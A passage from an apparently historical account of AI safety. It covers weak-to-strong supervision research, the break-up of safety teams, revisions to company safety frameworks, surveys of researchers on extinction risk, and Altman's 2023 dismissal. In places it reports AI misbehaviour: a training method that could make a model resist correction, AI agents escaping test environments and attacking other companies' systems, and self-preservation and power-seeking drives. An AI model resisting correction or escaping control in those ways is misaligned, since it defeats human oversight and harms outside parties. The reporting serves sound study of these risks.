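Students nearly always beat their supervisors, which was not obvious in advance. But they did worst at predicting what people will prefer, the task that matters most because developers use these predictions to train their chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that the usual training on human ratings would probably work badly for superhuman models. The chess results are also discouraging. With the same supervisor, a larger student recovered a smaller share of the gap, and the gap between people and a superintelligence would be very large. The language tasks showed the opposite trend, and nobody knew why.

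The confidence method lets the student keep its own answer when it disagrees with the label. In these experiments, the student usually disagreed because its answer was more accurate. The same method would make a system harder to correct if it disagreed because it had a different goal. The experiments could not test for this effect, since none of the students had any reason to mislead its supervisor.

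Training a large model on flawed labels also seemed to make its existing knowledge easier to extract. A very simple program that read answers from the model's internal activity was correct 72% of the time before the model was trained on weak labels, and a program of the same kind was correct 78% of the time afterward. Training the whole model on correct answers gave 82%, so the weak labels closed 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%.

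The researchers named two ways in which their setup was probably too easy. Future models will be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than these students copied a small model's mistakes. The students had also read text by people who could already do the tasks, whereas no superintelligence will have read superhuman answers by others. None of the methods worked on every task, and Burns and colleagues offered them as proofs of concept rather than practical methods. They had not yet tested whether another AI, trained to score well by a student's judgements, would find loopholes in them. The stronger model learned a task from the weaker one and then did it better, so Kahn was too generous in describing the experiment as getting a weaker model to control a stronger one.

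### Teams that moved or disappeared

Superalignment was meant for systems that did not exist yet. In late 2023 OpenAI set up a second team, Preparedness, to test its current models for dangerous abilities. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's first head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to research on reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the post by April 2025 to work on healthcare as what he called an intern. OpenAI then divided the work among several teams and put a committee of staff, the Safety Advisory Group, in charge of the decisions. In February 2026 it hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic and broke up Mission Alignment, a small team created in 2024. Another team, AGI Readiness, had lasted until October 2024.

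Microsoft and Meta were cutting teams that worked mainly on present harms while OpenAI was still creating safety teams. In March 2023, in the week that GPT-4 came out, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which had helped designers turn the company's principles into products. The team had about 30 people in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. In a recording that Platformer obtained, a Microsoft executive told the team during the reorganisation that Kevin Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Scott signed the extinction statement in May 2023. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules, but lost many of the people who had helped product teams follow them.

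In November 2023, according to The Information, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the group that builds generative AI products. Meta said they would continue to work on responsible AI there. That may be true, and advice often has more effect when it comes from a colleague on the same project, but a researcher in a product group reports to someone with a release date to meet. In Microsoft's case, the recording points to haste to release products as the reason for the cuts, rather than to fear of extinction crowding out work on present harms. People worried about extinction also complained of that haste.

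Google DeepMind, by contrast, kept its alignment researchers together. In February 2024 it brought them and its other safety staff into one organisation. That August, the team working on AGI reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. The team also helped write the company's safety framework.

### How a threshold triggers a precaution

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, after advice from Paul Christiano and the testing group at his Alignment Research Center. Anthropic (2023) set out a series of AI Safety Levels, borrowing the idea from biology laboratories, which take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. Level 1 was for harmless systems such as a chess program, and Level 2 was for the chatbots of the day, which might offer some information about biological weapons but not reliably enough to be useful.

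A model reached Level 3 if it substantially increased the risk that somebody would deliberately cause a catastrophe, which Anthropic took to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also reached Level 3 if it passed half of a set of tests of whether it could copy itself and survive without help. Anthropic promised to run tests during training that would give warning before a model reached Level 3. Once the tests gave that warning, Anthropic had to make the model very hard for criminals to steal before training it further. It could release the model only after experts had tried and failed to misuse it. If these precautions were not ready, it had to pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a paper Anthropic wrote for the British government, called this commitment to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

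In December, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each model low, medium, high or critical for each of four dangers. For biological weapons, a model rated medium could give useful help to an expert, and one rated high could give it to anyone who had taken an introductory biology course. A model rated critical could help anybody, or make the weapon itself if connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI would rate each model before and after adding safeguards. If a model was still rated high with safeguards, OpenAI could keep developing it but not release it, and if it was still rated critical, OpenAI had to stop developing it.

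Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. The company called its thresholds critical capability levels and planned to test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it had grown sixfold.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Catastrophic misuse, and systems that act and copy themselves without help | Hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy | Hacking, biological weapons, autonomy, and automated AI research |
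| If precautions are not ready | Pause training or delay release | No release above "medium", no further development above "high" | Pause, or take other steps such as more precise tests |

All three frameworks relied on the company to test its own models and act on the results, and the tests were new. OpenAI called its own thresholds speculative. Anthropic, which had left Level 4 undefined, compared the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it". When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it found that it had run one round of tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). More seriously, some of the tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to do its best, which can cause a test to miss a dangerous ability.

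### How OpenAI's rules changed

OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April, tracks three kinds of danger instead of four. It no longer includes persuasion, which OpenAI said it would address through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model it rated high-risk if it had taken suitable precautions, and might even release one rated critical if a competitor had already released something similar.

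The first change is smaller than it looks, because the old rules also allowed OpenAI to release a dangerous model once safeguards had brought its rating down to medium. The second matters more because it makes OpenAI's limit depend on its least careful rival. If several companies adopt the same rule, the first to abandon its limit frees all the others from theirs.

*Introducing Superalignment* had been about systems that act against people's wishes, but OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework said very little about them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, welcomed the new version's coverage of misaligned models used inside the company before release. The reviewer also found that the new version rarely states how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, and so "isn't much of a commitment". The escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 suggests that OpenAI was right to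 add misaligned internal models to the framework, although doing so did not prevent the escape. In May 2026, OpenAI published another document to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and Europe, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis for those practices (OpenAI, 2026).

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's rules held for longer, and they worked in one important case. In May 2025 the company activated its Level 3 precautions for a new model, including programs that screen questions and answers for help with weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the rules made it develop those programs.

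Anthropic had also been loosening the policy. The 2023 version let it relax its limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the October 2024 version, it could consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which made that change, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below. In May, days before the Level 3 precautions took effect, it decided that they did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good, but it is awkward for a company to revise a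 rule just before having to follow it.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. The main reason given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its chance to do useful safety research. According to Slashdot, chief science officer Jared Kaplan told TIME that "we didn't really feel" that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

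Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. It had expected to know when a model crossed a threshold, but often it could not tell. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, and by the time such trials end, more powerful models are available. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. Some precautions it had in mind for later levels, such as security that could keep out the best-equipped intelligence agencies, were beyond any single company.

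Anthropic has replaced the commitment with a report on its models' risks, published every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding. It separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have one has its own risks under control and Anthropic does not. Neither situation is likely while several companies have similarly capable models and disagree about what is safe.

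Some outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that people who follow the company closely had come to doubt whether any laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Semafor quotes an Anthropic board member who defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to be untied, and a safety commitment is likewise meant to bind a company when keeping it becomes difficult.

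In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund share much the same worry but are less critical. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will weaken theirs and offer nothing in exchange. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not have kept. They object more to Anthropic still setting its own goals and assessing its own work, since outside review of its risk reports is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. If no company can stop alone, they argue, Anthropic should be pressing much harder for laws that would stop all of them.

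They also mention an argument in Anthropic's favour. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company into very expensive precautions or a pause, so it had a motive not to declare it. A similar problem had just arisen with one threshold, a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model had not crossed it, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one, a model that could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic may have been right about the model, and it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage, but it changed the rule just when outsiders would most have wanted it to stay in place.

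In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, as any company can. In September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, which Anthropic had promised in 2023 to do on its own.

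## What surveys of AI researchers found

Most AI researchers signed neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement, so the signatures don't show how common the fear was in the profession. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asked more AI researchers about the risk than anyone had before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 people; the final version appeared in a journal in 2025. The median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the wording of the question, that AI would cause human extinction or something about as bad.

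### Who answered

AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. It found email addresses for 20,066 of about 21,800 people, but 1,607 of the addresses bounced. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 15% took part. A trial had shown that paying people raised the response rate, so AI Impacts offered everyone $50. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people who already worried about extinction.

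A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey this large, but the people who answered may have differed from those who did not. To compare them, Grace and colleagues looked up public details of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person invited.

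These gaps matter only if the missing people think differently. Respondents in industry and in universities gave the same median, 5%. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but made up only about a tenth of either group. People from Asia were also somewhat under-represented, and respondents who took their first degree there gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America. If more people from Asia had responded, the results would probably have been more alarming.

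### Four questions about catastrophe

Nearly every respondent answered two questions about catastrophe. For the general one, respondents assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The other was one of three more specific questions, assigned at random. The preprint of the same paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the mean answers to those three.

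| Outcome whose probability people estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, "e.g. human extinction", if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
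| Future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose ten people answer 0, 0, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 15, 40 and 80%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 16%, and three-quarters of that comes from the last two answers. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thought, while the mean is more useful to someone who trusts every respondent equally and wants a single probability.

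The often-quoted range of "38% to 51%" of researchers runs from the lowest to the highest figure in the last column. The general question probably drew lower answers because people had to divide 100 points among five outcomes, which left fewer for the worst. The range also depends on the cutoff, because it includes everyone who answered exactly 10%, and people like round numbers. On the loss-of-control question, the median was exactly 10%, so at most half of the respondents can have answered above that.

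People who were asked about a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI gave it a higher probability than people who were asked about a catastrophe from AI of any kind, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe. The average was 3.2 points higher and the median was twice as high, with only a few words changed in the question. AI Impacts had assigned the questions at random, and a gap in the averages that large would rarely arise by chance in samples of this size. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine, or some people may have estimated the chance of catastrophe assuming humanity had already lost control.

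Headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw "a 5 percent chance" of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Five percent was the median answer to three of the four questions, but none of them was about extinction alone. In 2023, before this survey took place, a different claim had circulated that half of all AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more. That claim was based on the 2022 edition's loss-of-control question, which only 162 people answered.

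AI Impacts accepts part of this criticism. Its *FAQ* on methods says that nobody can tell how much of their probability respondents assigned to literal extinction, though some evidence suggests the share was low. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and AI researchers often seem more worried about those.

### Optimists who wanted more safety research

Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Nearly two-thirds of all respondents gave some chance to both extremes, so dividing the profession into people who fear AI and people who welcome it would misrepresent most of its members.

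Seventy percent of respondents said society should give research on reducing AI's risks more priority than it did at the time. AI Impacts defined this research broadly, including work on making models easier to interpret. A smaller share, 54%, called the alignment problem very important or one of the most important problems in the field, after reading a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI would give people what they asked for rather than what they wanted. Respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI.

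The survey results offered little support for the pause letter. When researchers were asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most hopeful for humanity, 38% chose faster and 35% chose slower, including 5% who chose much slower.

The survey also found that 55% of respondents thought people's concerns about future risks from AI rested largely or almost entirely on misunderstandings of AI research. This may not mean that respondents dismissed the risks themselves. The question did not specify whose concerns it meant, and Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents had the general public in mind. A researcher can take a 5% chance of catastrophe seriously and still think that most people misunderstand the risk.

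The other result concerns power-seeking, on which Carlsmith's argument depends. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. More than four-fifths of respondents thought it likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. They judged taking actions to gain power the least likely trait, and it was the only one with a median answer below an even chance. This counts against confident predictions of takeover such as Yudkowsky's, but it is compatible with an estimate of 5%, since Carlsmith reached about that figure while judging two of his six premises less likely than not.

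Researchers agreed much more about nearer dangers. When asked about the next thirty years, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 73% said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control people, and 71% of worsening inequality. These are close to the harms that Gebru and her colleagues had accused the pause letter of neglecting. Researchers as a group were concerned about them while also giving extinction a 5% chance.

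### What changed between 2016 and 2023

AI Impacts had asked many of the same questions in 2016 and again in the summer of 2022, when 738 people responded, 17% of those invited. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys, but the median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both later surveys. The share of respondents who wanted safety research given more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022.

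Researchers' answers changed surprisingly little between 2022 and 2023, even though in those 14 months OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Hinton left Google, and hundreds of well-known people signed the extinction statement. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and answers to the two extinction questions asked in both years barely moved. Support for safety research rose by only two points. Researchers across the field were already about this worried before the famous warnings, which did not noticeably increase their concern.

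Researchers did come to expect powerful AI sooner. In 2022 they gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060, and in 2023 they gave the same chance by 2047. But they thought it no more dangerous than before. Someone who believes that the risk comes mainly from having too little time to prepare would have expected their estimate of the danger to rise as well.

### People who declined or regretted taking part

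Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions but declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that required respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence would exist, since not every researcher expects it. His objection applies to the general question but not to the three about extinction, which did not require that assumption and drew higher estimates.

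Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it, because the questions did not explain how AI would cause extinction, what it would be able to do or when. This objection is hard to answer, because a respondent who imagines an engineered virus and one who imagines a slow loss of political power are estimating different things, and the survey combines their estimates.

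Margaret Mitchell ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey, as she usually does with unsolicited requests for work. She suspected that busy senior researchers had done the same and that most respondents were junior. Senior researchers did respond less often, but this made little difference to the result. Of all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 59% of those with more than 1,000 citations, 56% of those with more than 10,000, and 48% of those with 20 years or more in their field. Mitchell also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, where researchers who prioritize present harms publish their work. Including them might well have lowered the estimates.

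Other critics pointed to the project's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy also funds work on reducing existential risk. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered that she had written one of the best collections of arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. AI Impacts adds that much of the money went to paying respondents, to reduce bias. The funding is a fair reason to check the methods carefully, but the critics did not show that it changed any result.

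The most serious possibility is that people who thought the subject was nonsense did not take the survey. AI Impacts has good evidence against the related suspicion that activists flooded it. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of machines smarter than people, and the median estimate among those who had thought about it little or very little was still 5%. Few people quit when they reached the questions about extinction, since 95% of those who began the survey finished it.

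But none of this shows what people who never started the survey thought. If some of them would have answered below 5% and the rest would have answered like the respondents, the median for an extremely bad outcome would fall below 5% only if the dismissive group made up at least about one in six of those who didn't answer. In its 2024 survey, AI Impacts invited people who were not taking part to explain why, and two of the 12 who did so mentioned objections to the effects of such research. Twelve replies from tens of thousands of invitations are far too few to show how large the dismissive group was.

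### Language researchers and professional forecasters

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed natural language processing (NLP) researchers in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* Their question was different, asking whether it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. The sample was 327 active authors, about 5% of those eligible, and Americans were heavily over-represented.

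The figure resembles the 38% in the AI Impacts survey, but the two measure different things. Someone who puts the risk at 2% might reasonably call it either plausible or implausible, and the survey offered no neutral answer, although respondents could say that the question was badly posed. A nuclear war also might not cause extinction. The result shows that a sizeable minority took a disaster of this size seriously when most of the public had never used a chatbot.

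In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together specialists and 88 superforecasters, who had strong records of predicting geopolitical events. Participants spent months estimating various risks and trying to persuade one another, with money for those who succeeded. The table gives their median estimates that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, as Grace and colleagues report them.

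| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times that of the superforecasters. It was lower than the AI Impacts medians, but the two groups of experts may not have disagreed, because the tournament counted only extinction, whereas AI Impacts also counted permanent disempowerment. The wide interval for the AI experts shows that a small group can establish little about experts in general.

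Few participants changed their minds after months of argument about AI, even among the most active. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI, which would explain why the arguments had so little effect. Carlsmith and Yudkowsky similarly disagree about how to frame the problem, and no single fact about neural networks would settle which of them has the right starting point.

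The superforecasters have a strong record, but they earned it on questions such as elections and wars, where similar events have happened before and the answer arrives within a few years. The AI experts know the technology better, but people who expect AI to matter enormously are more likely to choose to work on it.

Who is surveyed matters even more among people who work on existential risk. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in that field and in AI safety asked them to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, not only AI, and few people attend such a summit unless they already think the danger is serious. Their median is five times that of the AI authors surveyed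 in 2023, but most of the difference is probably due to who answered, and the figures are not evidence that AI researchers have become more worried.

The summit's attendees gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs of 2025. On average they leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, the danger that dominated the dispute in 2023, but 43 of the 59 wanted more spent on preventing people from using AI to seize power.

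### Tool or agent

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 answers, a response rate of about 10%. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme in which Field took part.

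Field found that people who agreed that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that someone could always switch off a misbehaving AI. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". People who hold the opposite view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", believe that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. The split closely resembles the disagreement between LeCun and Hinton over the off switch.

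Still, the two camps agreed on some points. Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought those risks were generally overstated. Only 35% believed people could always turn off a misbehaving AI.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", another name for the argument about instrumental subgoals. People who knew it better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worry may also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about alignment. A small group of safety researchers, who knew the terms and were far more worried than anyone else, could also account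 for much of the correlation.

Field's own experiment gives another reason for doubt. He had respondents read a short passage, such as Russell's argument about alignment or a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. None of the passages had a statistically significant effect on opinions. One short text may be too little to change people's minds, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, but if ignorance of the basic argument were the main obstacle, reading it should have made some difference.

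### How far wording changes the answers

Wording affected forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys even more than it affected answers to the extinction questions. Respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't expect machines to do the same for every *occupation* until 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. Answers also depended on the question format. The even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away when people had to name a year for a given probability, and 34 years away when they had to name a probability for a given year.

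Estimates of small risks can shift far more. In a related experiment by the organisers of the persuasion tournament, one group of college graduates saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, before estimating the risk from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked only for a percentage.

AI Impacts doubts that its respondents made this kind of mistake. It argues that someone who believed the risk was one in a million, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1, not 5. Respondents who had thought most about the subject, and so had presumably come across other small probabilities, also gave somewhat higher answers than the rest. These are good reasons to think that people who wrote 5% did not mean 0.0001%, but weaker reasons to think that anyone had a settled number in mind before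 AI Impacts asked for one.

Some of the respondents' predictions about technology have already failed. In 2023 they thought AI would need about 22 years to prove theorems fit for the best mathematical journals, and that a machine would need 17 to install the wiring in a new house. Three years later, OpenAI posted hundreds of mathematical results from one model. Such a large error about their own field is a reason to distrust their estimates of existential risk, which is much harder to predict. The error does not show whether those estimates were too high or too low, although people who had foreseen such fast progress might well have been more worried.

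### Are such probabilities any use to governments?

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton critics of the pause letter, argue that better surveys would not help, because nobody has a sound way to estimate these probabilities. An insurer can estimate the chance that a driver will crash by counting accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. A theory can sometimes substitute for past cases. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to calculate how often large ones should occur. No comparable theory connects progress in AI with loss of control.

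That leaves personal judgement, which a stranger has reason to trust only if the forecaster has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could be long enough. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet they calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better score.

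The number is in the trillions mostly because they assume the two people forecast different events, so luck in the choice of events hides the difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough. But nobody makes 100,000 comparable forecasts either, so their conclusion still holds.

They also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. Another common scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who says 0% about something that then happens, which gives cautious forecasters a reason to estimate high. This part of the argument is less convincing, because AI researchers also have careers and salaries that depend on believing their work is not dangerous. The superforecasters also gave the lowest estimates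 in the tournament, even though the overlap with effective altruism should have made them more fearful.

Narayanan and Kapoor see a political problem as well as a mathematical one. They argue that a democratic government should be able to justify its decisions to the people those decisions burden, and that it can't do this with a number nobody can explain. They give the example of a ban on releasing powerful models for anyone to download, which would deprive many people and companies of something valuable because of a speculative danger.

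Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, disagreed. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* argued that putting probabilities on rare or unprecedented events is useful in general and can be useful for policy. AI Impacts makes the related point that governments cannot avoid guessing. A government that allows open release has also acted on an estimate, that the danger is small enough to accept, and it can't justify that estimate any better than a government that restricts release can justify its own.

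How much the unreliability matters depends on what a government wants to do. More money for safety research would be sensible whether the risk is 0.38% or 25%. A ban on open models would have much greater drawbacks, and a government that justified one with the median answer to an email survey would deserve the criticism. AI Impacts says only that its results refute the once common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried, and that they should lead to a serious investigation of the danger.

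Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that, unlike with asteroids, hardly any evidence could change a forecaster's mind about existential risk from AI. That is less true now that AI agents have escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Researchers can count such incidents and measure whether they become rarer as developers respond, although they can't calculate the probability of an existential catastrophe from counts of smaller failures.

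## The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Five days later he was returning to the job, and three of the four were leaving the board. Most of the evidence since then suggests that the directors dismissed him because they believed he was not honest with them, including about safety. At the time, many people assumed that the cause was fear of AI.

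### A board that did not answer to investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary to raise money, and capped the profits investors could take. The non-profit's board still controlled the whole organisation, and its duty was to ensure that AGI benefited all of humanity. Investors had no vote on who sat on the board, and OpenAI advised them to think of their money as a kind of donation. Microsoft had promised more than $10 billion but had no seat.

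Under the bylaws, a majority of the directors could remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, but three left during the year. The remaining six were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders who held no shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University.

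Four votes were enough on a board of six, but would not have been on a board of nine. Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Part of his testimony appears in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*.

### Five days

The directors dismissed Altman on a video call at about noon on Friday. They wrote in their announcement (OpenAI, 2023) that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no examples. They appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, and removed Brockman as chairman of the board but expected him to stay at the company. Brockman resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers, including Aleksander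 Mądry, who led the Preparedness team.

Microsoft had received almost no notice of the dismissal. Over the weekend, it and other investors pressed for Altman's return. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without him and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

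Murati, whom the board had just promoted, also worked to bring Altman back. When he asked her whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she answered, "Sam this is very bad". CBS News quoted the message from the later trial. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* dates her time in charge from 17 to 19 November. Late on Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Earlier that year, Shear had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 50%, and he wanted AI development to proceed much more slowly.

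On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research group. In a letter, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow them unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed the letter and publicly said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many of the staff were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

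Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman agreed to an outside investigation.

### A safety dispute or a research advance?

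There were good reasons to suspect a dispute over safety. Sutskever co-led the Superalignment team, Toner had once worked at Open Philanthropy, and the board's new chief executive, Shear, feared AI. But shortly after taking the job, Shear wrote that he had checked the reasons for Altman's removal before accepting, and that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. He was relying on what the directors told him, and he badly needed to calm the staff. Still, someone with his views had little reason to hide a safety dispute. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had also told employees much the same on Saturday.

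Sutskever's testimony also contains some evidence that safety concerns influenced the dismissal. During the weekend, the directors held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. According to press reports at the time, Dario Amodei simply turned the idea down. Sutskever remembered the Amodeis as excited about it but worried about practical obstacles, which soon ended the talks. He was "very unhappy" with the idea, while the other directors were much more open to it. So at least some of them were willing to hand OpenAI to the leaders of a company that presented itself as safer. This shows whom they trusted to run OpenAI after Altman, but they may still have dismissed him for other reasons.

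Another explanation appeared on 22 November, when news reports said researchers had warned the board about a discovery that might threaten humanity. The discovery was a project called Q\*, which could reportedly do mathematics at the level of a schoolchild. The project was real, and it seems to have led to the reasoning models that OpenAI released from 2024. But the directors have not given it as a reason in any later account, and the company's own investigation found that the pace of development did not cause the dismissal. Sutskever had also been thinking about dismissing Altman since at least the autumn of 2022, so a discovery in late 2023 cannot explain why he first considered it.

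### Toner's paper

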